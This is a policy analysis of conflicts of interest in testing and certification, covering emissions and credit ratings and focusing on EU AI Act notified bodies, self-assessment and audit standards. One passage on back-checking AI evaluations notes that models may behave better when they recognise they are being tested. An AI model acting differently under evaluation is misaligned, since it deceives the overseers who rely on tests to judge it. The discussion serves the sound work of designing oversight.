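Evidence on the effect of choice alone can come from markets where the client chooses the tester but the state fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state set the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers could go to any station open to the public, and most stations also repaired cars, so a loyal customer was worth far more than the test fee. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

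For each additional station within 0.2 miles, the pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers adjusted for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood.

This study was observational, and stations in crowded areas might differ in other ways. But Bennett and colleagues found that fleet stations, where organisations such as police departments and utilities test only their own vehicles, did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. The effect of competition was also stronger for older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate. These findings make competition for customers the most likely explanation for the leniency.

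After similar adjustments, fleet stations also passed about four percentage points fewer vehicles than the public stations. In-house testing is therefore not always more lenient, at least where the owner gains little from keeping a faulty vehicle on the road.

Nearly all the New York inspectors were paid by the hour, so the EU's ban on paying assessment staff by results would have changed little there. The pressure on them came from their stations' need for customers.

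Studies from other countries support the same conclusion. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (2022) bases its finding on 22.5 million tests in Sweden, where the authorities had designed the market to discourage cheating. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that misreporting in Chile began as soon as there was any competition. Giving each local market to a single inspection company lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse. This arrangement also takes the choice of inspector away from the client, though companies can still compete for the right to serve a market. It may suit fields with too few assessors for random assignment.

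### Credit ratings

The evidence on who pays is less clear. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the largest agencies charge the issuer of the bond they rate. Researchers often compare them with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that charges investors.

Some of these comparisons suggest that payment by issuers inflates ratings. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* found that among companies with the same rating from S&P, one of the largest agencies, those that Egan-Jones rated lower were riskier. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Strobl and Xia, in which the ratings of an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

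But *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found no consistent advantage for either model. Issuer-paid S&P was stricter and more accurate than investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which is also issuer-paid, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Some investors must hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond with a high yield gets a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade such bonds. Changing who pays may therefore replace one bias with another. The central pool in Gujarat largely avoided this because the study funded it and auditors received the same fee whatever they found.

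Ratings can also be too high even when every agency is honest. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) distinguishes agencies that give in to a client from "rating shopping", in which a company approaches several agencies and hires the most favourable one. If three honest agencies would rate a bond 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 because each makes random errors, and the company hires the one that would give it a 7, investors see an inflated rating. Random assignment or a duty to publish every result can prevent this, but rules on ownership, staff and consultancy cannot.

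These disputes are hard to settle because ratings have no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks. Even a bond whose good rating was justified may default by chance.

### Could anyone back-check an AI test?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator choose AI auditors or that a central fund pay them. The AI Act gives the European Commission a role in some assessments. Back-checks are a more technical problem because they need both a repeatable measurement and an agreed right answer.

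Many AI tests can be repeated. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, but pollution also varied from day to day, and the researchers in Gujarat averaged over many readings to deal with this. Suppose one evaluator gets a dangerous answer in 4 out of 200 attempts and a second gets one in 7 out of 200. Both results could easily come from the same model. If the counts were 400 and 700 out of 20,000, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. Unlike a river, software can be copied exactly, so the developer can keep what the first evaluator tested. The back-checker needs that copy with the same settings and safety filters, since a later version may behave differently.

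An agreed right answer is harder to find for AI than it was in Gujarat, where anyone could compare a reading with the 150-milligram limit. Some AI tests are nearly as clear, such as whether a program written by the model works or whether the model broke into a simulated computer. But two honest experts may disagree about whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, or whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. In those cases, a different result from a back-check doesn't prove that the first evaluator was lenient. Supervisors could have several independent experts grade the same answers to find out how often they normally disagree, then investigate evaluators whose grades differ from the rest by much more than that and always favour the client.

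A second team that repeats an evaluation exactly will miss a dangerous ability if the first team missed it by using weak prompts or stopping too early. Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test, much as a factory might switch on its filters for the auditor. Gujarat's back-checkers avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. An AI back-checker would need to be free to vary the test and to examine how the model behaves in ordinary use.

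## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider (whoever develops a system and sells it under its own name) assesses most high-risk systems itself, in a procedure called internal control. Notified bodies assess only a few systems, namely some biometric systems and AI in products whose own law requires an outside assessment. Legislators changed several of the 2024 Act's rules on notified bodies in July 2026, before any of these assessments had become compulsory.

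### Which systems need a notified body

High-risk biometric systems use physical or behavioural data, such as faces and voices, to identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Under Article 43(1) of the Act, a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards for high-risk AI can either assess such a system itself or hire a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must hire a notified body. The European Commission can write substitutes for missing standards, called common specifications, which have the same effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the latest changes marked.

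Notified bodies would therefore lose some business if the standards were complete. Article 31(12) also requires them to take part in European standardisation, or at least to keep up with it. A certifier that helps to write the biometric standards has some commercial interest in those standards being late or hard to apply in full. This concern is only theoretical, and certifiers know a lot about what assessors can test. Still, the potential conflict is a reason for standards committees to record who earns money from assessments.

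A provider cannot choose its notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions are going to use the system. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. For EU institutions this is the European Data Protection Supervisor, and for police it is normally a data protection authority. This rule applies only when the system undergoes an outside assessment. A company that sells face recognition to the police and has fully applied the standards can still choose internal control.

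Having a public authority assess the system removes the main commercial conflict, because the authority does not need the provider's repeat business. It also creates a self-review threat, because the same authority must later supervise the system it approved. If the system repeatedly misidentifies innocent people as suspects, the authority will have to consider whether its own assessment was at fault.

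For AI in products, the Act relies on the product laws listed in Section A of its Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts, toys and gas appliances. An AI system covered by these laws is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and the product needs a third-party assessment for health or safety reasons. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. For example, if a boiler has an AI system that shuts off the gas when it detects an unsafe flame, the notified body that examines the boiler must also examine the AI system.

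Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps this option for products with AI if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The Regulation also moved machinery out of this part of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

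| AI system | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body, or a market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration, asylum or EU institutions | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
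| Safety component of a boiler, lift or medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 Regulation postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Germany's upper house of parliament cleared the law implementing the AI Act only in July 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026).

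The rules also exempt systems already on sale. A company that sells the first unit of a face recognition system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Notified bodies may therefore have little biometric work at first, and those with few clients would depend more on each one.

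### How Article 31 differs from the general template

Article 31 sets out what a notified body must be. Much of it repeats Article R17 of the 2008 Decision, including the ban on conflicting activities "in particular" consultancy, and the duty to carry liability insurance unless the state is liable. The text on the European Commission's *Article 31* page also contains some additions and some surprising omissions:

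| | Article R17 | Article 31 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the client's competitors | Not mentioned | Required |
| Certifiers that belong to a trade association | Allowed if independent | No exception for them |
| Ban on design, marketing and use | Covers the products that the body assesses | Covers high-risk AI systems in general |
| Pay of top managers and assessors | May not depend on the number or results of assessments | Not mentioned |
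| Pressures and inducements, especially financial | Body and staff must be free of them | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity | Not mentioned | "Suitable" requirements |

The requirement that a notified body be independent of the provider's competitors protects the provider rather than the public. A certifier with ties to a rival could assess the provider too strictly, or could pass on what it learned about the provider's training data. The rule would also make it hard for a trade association's test house to qualify, since its owners compete with the companies it would certify.

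Read literally, the requirement to be independent of a provider's competitors would make it hard for a notified body to serve competing providers. If it certifies face recognition systems from two companies, it receives fees from a competitor of each. The Medical Device Regulation contains nearly the same rule but adds that a notified body may still assess competing manufacturers. The AI Act has no such provision. Authorities will presumably allow the practice anyway, because a notified body that could serve only one company in each market would be far more dependent on that client.

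Article 31(6) requires a notified body to document and apply a structure and procedures that safeguard impartiality throughout the organisation. This suits a large certification group, whose ties change every month, better than a list of bans alone would. But, much like clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17065, it relies on the body to find its own conflicts.

Article 31(7) requires a notified body and its subsidiaries, subcontractors and staff to keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities of the member state where they work. This makes it safer for a provider to open its data to an outsider, but it also means that other experts will rarely be able to check whether the notified body judged the data well.

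#### Paying assessors by results

The most serious gap in Article 31 is that it has no rule on reviewers' pay. If a notified body paid its reviewers €500 for every AI system they approved and nothing for a refusal, it would plainly violate Article R17, but an authority applying Article 31 would have to object on more general grounds.

Article 32 lets authorities presume that a certifier complies with Article 31 if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, as far as those standards cover the article's requirements. This makes compliance easier to prove, but it does not fill the gap because it cannot add a duty that Article 31 lacks. ISO/IEC 17065 does not fill the gap either, since it has no ban on pay by results.

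Accreditation bodies also check requirements that go beyond the standard. *Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025), the specification of the Dutch accreditation council (RvA) for bodies that want to be notified, requires a separate check wherever a product law is stricter than the standard. The council checks all such requirements at the first assessment, then checks those the standard does not cover at least once in each accreditation cycle. For a certifier of gas boilers, these checks include the pay rule, but no such rule applies to a certifier of face recognition.

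The best remaining argument against this kind of pay rests on Article 31(6), because a body that rewards its assessors for approvals is hardly organised to safeguard impartiality. An authority could reasonably refuse to designate the body on that ground. The gap matters less for bodies that also certify boilers or medical devices, since the product laws already forbid them to pay assessors this way and few would keep a second pay system for AI. It matters most for a new firm that assesses only biometric systems.

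### The first accreditations

On 10 March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a large German certification group, announced that the Dutch council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and that it was the first body accredited for such systems under the AI Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a large British certification group that also publishes the UK's national standards, announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same council for the same three kinds.

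DEKRA described itself as authorised to conduct conformity assessments, and the trade site Biometric Update repeated this in *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The claim was premature if DEKRA had only been accredited, because a notifying authority must still designate and notify an accredited body. Neither company's announcement mentioned a notification. The Commission must keep a public list of notified bodies.

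Neither company named the standard that the council had used, but it may have been ISO/IEC 17065. RvA's *Call for interest* asked organisations whether they wanted accreditation to that standard for a similar task, certifying machine-learning safety components in machinery. The council's general specification of September 2025 did not yet cover the AI Act, although RvA's *Our customer awareness* says the council had been preparing for it since 2024.

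BSI did not explain why its accreditation was temporary. The council's policy rules, published in the Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch official gazette, include a temporary accreditation "under restrictive conditions", and BSI may hold one. This would make sense for AI, because no provider yet needed a certificate and the council could hardly have watched BSI carry out a normal assessment.

DEKRA's announcement also shows a certifier's interest in the timing of the law. DEKRA urged manufacturers to seek certification before the August 2026 deadline and called early certification a "competitive differentiator". Four months later, legislators postponed the deadline by 16 months. A provider that had hurried to buy an assessment would have paid well before the law required one.

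### What counts as "use" and "consultancy"

Article 31(5) bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems. The ban on use is harder to apply to AI than it was to boilers, because a certification group with thousands of employees may well screen job applicants with AI, and the Act classes many hiring systems as high-risk.

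Article 31(4) allows a notified body to use "assessed" systems that it needs for its operations, or to use assessed systems for personal purposes. Read literally, this lets a certifier unlock its doors with a face recognition system it has certified, but not use a hiring tool it will never assess. This is the wrong way round, because using a hiring tool from a company it never assesses creates almost no conflict of interest. Using a client's product creates a small one, since the certifier would have to replace its own door locks if it withdrew the certificate.

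The most sensible reading is that the ban covers the kinds of system for which the body seeks designation, as Article R17 does for products. A notified body for face recognition could then use hiring software but not run a face recognition service for shops. Notifying authorities could avoid most disputes by asking each applicant to list the high-risk systems it uses and their suppliers.

#### Testing, training and advice from the same group

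Consultancy matters more because it brings in revenue. In its announcement, BSI presented the accreditation as a boost to its wider AI business, which includes AI Performance, a service that tests algorithms and datasets for developers. In a blog post about the accreditation, BSI also promoted early alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. BSI and DEKRA both sell training as well, and DEKRA has a consulting business in industrial safety.

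Certifying a company's AI management system is conformity assessment, not consultancy, although it makes the company a more valuable client. An open course on the AI Act also poses little risk of a conflict of interest, as long as the trainer does not work through one provider's own system. Paid testing before the assessment is harder to judge.

Suppose a provider asks a certification group to test its face recognition system in spring, then applies to the group's notified body in autumn. Reporting error rates by age and sex is part of ordinary testing, but if the spring report recommends adding 20,000 photographs of older women to the training data, the group has helped to develop the system. The notified body would then have to judge data that its colleagues recommended. Even without a recommendation, its assessors may hesitate to report a fault that their colleagues missed six months earlier.

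Article 31(5) covers any activity that "might conflict" with independence of judgement, so an authority can treat the recommendation as prohibited and the plain test as a risk to manage. A workable condition would require the provider to give the notified body every earlier test report, including unfavourable ones, and bar anyone who worked on those tests from the assessment.

The group could also give the advice through a separate company, because the bans in Article 31(5) apply to the notified body, its managers and its assessors. BSI's existing notified body, for example, is a Dutch company, BSI Group The Netherlands B.V. If a sister company gave the advice, only the general duties of independence and impartiality would apply, as with the boiler certifier in the same position. The Medical Device Regulation is stricter, because it forbids links to organisations that advise the manufacturer.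 The notified body might therefore have to refuse to assess an AI system for reading X-rays but be free to assess a face recognition system, even if its sister company had advised on both.

The Commission has planned guidelines on the competences and designation of AI notified bodies, according to a document on IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange. The guidelines would be a good place to define "use", "consultancy" and independence from competitors for these bodies.

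### Subcontractors and access to the model

AI expertise is scarce, so many notified bodies will want to bring it in from outside. Article 33 lets them subcontract specific tasks or give them to a subsidiary on much the same conditions as Article R20. In particular, the provider must agree, and the subcontractor or subsidiary must itself meet the requirements of Article 31. The AI Act adds that notified bodies must publish a list of their subsidiaries and keep the records on each subcontractor for five years after the contract ends.

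These conditions could rule out some of the best experts. Suppose a notified body wants a university laboratory to test an emotion recognition system. If a rival of the provider funds several of the laboratory's doctoral students, the laboratory is not independent of the provider's competitors. A grant from the provider itself would be a more serious conflict. Since large AI companies fund much academic research, authorities will have to decide how much funding makes a laboratory unsuitable, and how recent that funding must be.

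A notified body also cannot subcontract all of its work. Article 31(11) requires it to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate outside work, and to have permanently available technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. This rule protects independence as well as competence, because an assessor who does not understand a system has to rely on what the developer says about it.

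Annex VII of the Act sets out how a notified body assesses a biometric system. The notified body approves the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it is entitled to full access to the training, validation and testing data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself. It can also request access to the trained model and its parameters, but only when other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

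These powers would help against an AI equivalent of the PIP fraud, in which the certifier examined the manufacturer's paperwork but not the gel. The rules for follow-up after certification are weaker. The notified body must audit the provider periodically and "may" run more tests, but the Annex does not require unannounced visits. The Act also does not copy the device rules on rotating lead auditors. A provider must declare that it has not applied to another notified body at the same time, but, as with medical devices, it can still ask several for quotations.

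The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have removed notified bodies' powers to access data and run tests for AI in products. BSI (2026) objected in a position paper that biased or incomplete data might then go undetected. BSI sells such tests, but the objection was sound, because a notified body without access to the data has to rely on the provider's description of it. The final Regulation kept the powers.

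### Supervision of the notified bodies

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority. Article 28 bars the authority from selling assessments or consultancy, as the 2008 Decision does (European Commission, *Article 28*). The people who assess an applicant may not also decide whether to notify it. A member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body.

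If the Commission or another member state objects to a notification, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified. Once a body is operating, the national authority must investigate any well-founded doubts about it. If the doubts prove justified, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, as under the 2008 Decision.

The AI Act gives the Commission more power over notified bodies than the 2008 template does. If a member state fails to deal with an unfit notified body, Article 37 allows the Commission to suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, much as it can for medical devices, so a lenient government cannot protect a local body indefinitely. But the Act does not require the joint assessment teams that examine notified bodies for medical devices, so the Commission and other member states may learn about a problem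 only after certificates are in use.

Providers are also affected when their notified body loses its status, and the body must tell them within 10 days. The authority must assess the effect on existing certificates and require the body to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued. If the body's status is withdrawn, its other certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided that a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The second body must complete its own assessment within a year.

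Providers have a reason to avoid a notoriously lenient certifier, since they might have to repeat the assessment if an authority withdraws the certifier's designation. This incentive is weaker when authorities are less likely to act. With few AI notified bodies, an authority may hesitate to withdraw a designation if no other body could take over the certificates.

### Certifiers that already assess products

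Certifiers that have assessed boilers, lifts and medical devices for years will also assess most of the AI in them. The 2026 Regulation is meant to bring these certifiers under the AI Act without making them start again. A certifier can submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. A certifier designated under several product laws needs only one AI designation to cover them all.

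The condition about the product law could make the offer less useful than it looks. In its paper on the draft, BSI pointed out that some product laws, such as the Medical Device Regulation, have no single application. Until legislators change those laws, the certifier can reuse its old documents but not the whole procedure.

Unless the member state chooses otherwise, the authority that already supervises the certifier for the products it certifies also handles the single application. The authority already knows the certifier, which saves time and makes a change of ownership easier to spot. However, the authority may know much less about AI, and after many years it may trust the certifier too much.

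A new list of codes defines what each notified body may assess. One set of codes covers product laws, another covers the three kinds of biometric system, and a third covers the technology. A body that wants to assess image-based face recognition would need the codes for remote biometric identification and for machine learning on images and video. Generative AI and new technologies such as AI agents have separate codes. Narrow codes keep out certifiers that lack the right expertise, but they also reduce the number of bodies that can assess each system. If only two can, the provider has little choice of body, and so does an authority that wants a second opinion.

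#### The interim power

Under the amended Article 43(3), existing product certifiers can also assess AI before they have an AI designation if the authorities assessed their compliance with Article 31(4), (5), (10) and (11) as part of their existing notification. Those paragraphs cover independence, banned activities, integrity and competence. The certifiers must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028.

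The condition omits Article 31(6), which requires a documented system for safeguarding impartiality. This will usually make little difference, because the product laws and ISO/IEC 17065 already require something similar. But such a system is designed to detect conflicts in the certifier's existing work. A lift certifier with excellent procedures for detecting ties to lift makers may have no procedure for detecting that its corporate group has sold data services to an AI company.

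BSI, itself a product certifier, argued that certifiers had already shown their independence and integrity, and that only their competence in AI was in doubt, because nobody had examined their staff's knowledge of it. It wanted the authorities to treat the AI designation as an extension of the existing one. BSI is right about competence but goes too far on independence, because a firm is independent only in relation to particular companies. For example, an authority that checked a certifier's ties to pacemaker manufacturers did not check its ties to the companies that develop AI for pacemakers.

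The interim power may also expire before anyone is obliged to use a notified body for AI in a product. According to the Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, the power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The AI requirements for products do not apply until August 2028, about six months after that period ends. However, the article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a better reading is that a certifier that applied in time can continue until the authority decides. The Commission should confirm this, because otherwise manufacturers could face the new rules with very few bodies able to assess their products.

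### When the Commission assigns the notified body

The most interesting change for conflicts of interest is Article 75(1e). It applies to systems under the direct supervision of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body.

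Suppose a company called Lark trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build a system that flags airline customers who sound angry on the phone. This is emotion recognition, so the system is high-risk. Lark has applied only part of the harmonised standards, so it cannot use internal control. Because Lark made both the model and the system, it has to apply to the Commission.

The Commission then entrusts the assessment to a notified body with the codes for emotion recognition and generative AI. The body acts on the Commission's behalf and examines Lark's quality management system, documents and data. It also tests the AI system, for instance to see whether it works equally well for people with different accents. If the body performs poorly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. Lark pays the notified body's costs directly.

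Small changes in the facts would change who assesses the system and who chooses the assessor:

| Change in the facts | Who assesses | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Another company in Lark's group trained the model | A notified body, for the Commission | The Commission |
| An unrelated company trained the model | A notified body | Lark |
| Lark has fully applied the standards and prefers internal control | Lark | Nobody needs to |
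| Lark sells the system to the police for interviews | Unclear: Article 43(1) names a market surveillance authority, Article 75(1e) the Commission | Not Lark |

The second row shows that the reform is narrow. A rival selling the airline an identical product built on another company's model could choose its own certifier. The difference results from how work is divided between the AI Office and national authorities, not from which provider would put more pressure on an assessor.

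Within its narrow scope, Article 75(1e) separates choosing the assessor from paying it, as the Gujarat experiment did. A notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission instead of Lark. But Article 75(1e) does not require the experiment's other measures, which were a fixed fee from a common pool, random assignment and back-checks. The Regulation sets no fee schedule, so Lark could dispute the bill or pay late while the assessment is still under way.

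The notified body may also want other business from Lark. Suppose it earns €100,000 from the emotion recognition assessment, while its group earns €600,000 a year from certifying Lark's data centres and information security. Lark cannot choose who assesses its system, but it can take those other contracts elsewhere. The Commission would have to ask about such contracts before assigning the work.

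It is also unclear how the Commission will make its choice. BSI asked for transparent selection criteria and for clarity on whether this kind of assessment leads to an ordinary certificate and CE marking. The final text provides neither. It did replace "may" in the draft with "shall", so the Commission must now entrust the work to notified bodies. BSI had wanted their involvement to be predictable and not left to the Commission's discretion. The change suits notified bodies, but makes it harder for the AI Office to do an assessment with its own staff when every qualified body has a tie to the provider.

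The Commission could fix much of this without a new law. It could choose the notified body at random from those with the right codes and no significant contracts with the provider, and agree the fee before the work starts. It could also order back-checks, since the AI Office can require providers in this group to give it access to their systems and can appoint independent experts. A second team could then repeat a sample of the notified body's tests on the same version of Lark's system, and vary some of them to catch anything the first team missed.

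## AI systems and models that developers assess themselves under the AI Act

Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system, whereas a notified body would assess a product such as a breast implant. Article 43(2) of the AI Act prescribes this procedure for systems used in areas such as education, employment, policing and the courts. Frontier developers have even more freedom with their general-purpose models, because the Act requires no conformity assessment for them. Developers therefore mostly test these models themselves, and only a voluntary code commits them to bringing in outside evaluators.

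### Internal control for a recruitment tool

Suppose a company called Sorrel sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

Sorrel first decides whether the high-risk rules apply to it. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants does not, because it profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, and must register the system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council simplified this registration but kept it mandatory, partly because it lets the public hold providers to account.

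Sorrel must then make the tool meet the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It describes all this in its technical documentation, which must include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of this documentation.

The assessment, set out in Annex VI of the Act (*Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*), consists of three checks. Sorrel verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which covers matters such as testing procedures, data management and who is accountable for what. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

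Nobody outside Sorrel takes part in the assessment. Annex VI does not require a second person inside the company either, so the engineer who trained the ranking model may also decide that it complies. A certifier could not work this way under ISO/IEC 17065, which requires at least two people for each certificate.

If Sorrel is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The public entry includes a copy of the declaration but not the test results. Sorrel must keep the documentation for ten years and any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. According to the German technology association VDE, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. Sorrel could therefore retrain the tool every month without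 a new assessment if it had described the retraining and its limits in the original documentation.

Sorrel also sets its own pass mark. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that they have defined beforehand, but it doesn't specify any numbers. Suppose Sorrel decides that the tool must shortlist women at least 80% as often as men. In the test it shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of exactly 80%, so it passes. Among applicants over 50, it shortlists 28% of men and 14% of women, a ratio of only 50%, but Sorrel never looked at that group separately. The figures in its file are all true, but they don't show this gap. Sorrel may have breached its duty to examine the data for likely biases, but someone would have to notice the gap for the breach to be found.

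### Who may look afterwards

The national market surveillance authority has strong powers to detect problems. It can demand the tool's documentation and the data that Sorrel used to train and test it. It can also obtain the source code if it needs it and other checks have not been enough. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can see the documentation too. Under the July 2026 amendments, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority, which must reply without undue delay. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly. If the documents don't settle the matter, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the tool.

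Sorrel must itself report serious incidents, which include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. It can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its obligations as a provider.

The weakness of these powers is that authorities may not learn when to use them. Surgeons discovered the PIP fraud because they could see ruptured implants. An applicant who hears nothing after sending in a CV cannot tell whether the hiring tool discriminated or another candidate was better, and discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of applications. The employer has those records but may not want to find out that its hiring was unlawful. Authorities would therefore have to test tools without waiting for complaints. The EU database would help because they could draw a random sample from it.

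### The role of standards

Unlike a provider of face recognition, Sorrel may use internal control whether it has applied all, some or none of the harmonised standards. Applying a standard still helps Sorrel, because authorities then presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, approved the first such standard in June 2026: EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory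 purposes*).

The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration for a company like Sorrel. EN 18286 gives Sorrel a clearer way to meet Article 17, the first of the three checks in Annex VI. It does not establish that the ranking tool treats older women fairly, and separate standards cover risk management, logging and cybersecurity. Sorrel also decides for itself whether it has followed EN 18286, so the presumption of conformity rests on another self-assessment.

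AI companies can help write the standards they assess themselves against, so it matters who else is involved. Commission officials attend the responsible committee's meetings but do not draft the standards, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before publishing its reference. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations are more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry had called for the committees' minutes and working documents to be public and for a better balance of interests. Publishing the minutes would be a safeguard that takes little effort, because readers could see who had argued for a weaker requirement.

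### The case for and against self-assessment

In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators gave their main reason for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but systems such as hiring tools posed different kinds of risk. The legislators also limited it because providers know their systems best, software changes often, and outside assessment could have led to queues like those for medical devices.

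The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed self-assessment from the start. Their joint opinion of June 2021 recommended that a third party should generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on sale. Internal control creates both self-interest and self-review threats to impartiality, and each makes the other worse.

Outsiders may also distrust an honest internal assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible or independent. It attributes this to organisations carrying out such audits in different ways and rarely publishing the results. The Act's standards and documentation rules partly address the differences in method, but the Act does very little about the lack of publication.

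The legislators' argument was a good one in 2024, when hardly anyone had certified a hiring tool. It justifies waiting until certifiers have more experience, and Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control prevents harm, the Commission would need evidence from someone other than the providers, such as retests of a random sample of registered tools.

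Annex VI lets the same person build and check a system. The lack of experienced certifiers does not explain this, because a company can separate the two roles without a notified body. Sorrel could have a second employee review the file, or give the tests to a team that did not develop the tool. The Act could have required all but the smallest companies to do this.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

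Some providers will volunteer for an outside check, probably most often for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The standard requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation states which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest. A certifier audits the management system, normally returns every year and renews the certificate after three years.

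The certifier's impartiality rules come mainly from ISO/IEC 17021-1. Like the rules for product certifiers, they ban consultancy and internal audits for clients and require the certifier to deal with other threats to its impartiality. Anyone who has advised a client should stay out of its certification for at least two years. The client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for AI, mostly on auditors' knowledge of AI and how long an audit should take.

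*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) offers a four-grade scale for comparing such arrangements. The lowest grade is self-review. The second is review by another team in the same reporting line, and the third is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. In the highest grade, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. Internal control can fall in the lowest grade, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit falls in the third.

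A more independent auditor is of limited use, however, if it does not examine the AI system itself. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates concern an organisation's management, and an organisation can choose which of its activities to include. Sorrel could obtain one for the department that makes its interview calendar and leave out the ranking tool. Even if the tool is included, the auditor would check that Sorrel has a procedure for bias tests and follows it in the cases sampled. The auditor would not normally rerun the tests or assess whether 80% was the right threshold. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP had the same limitation.

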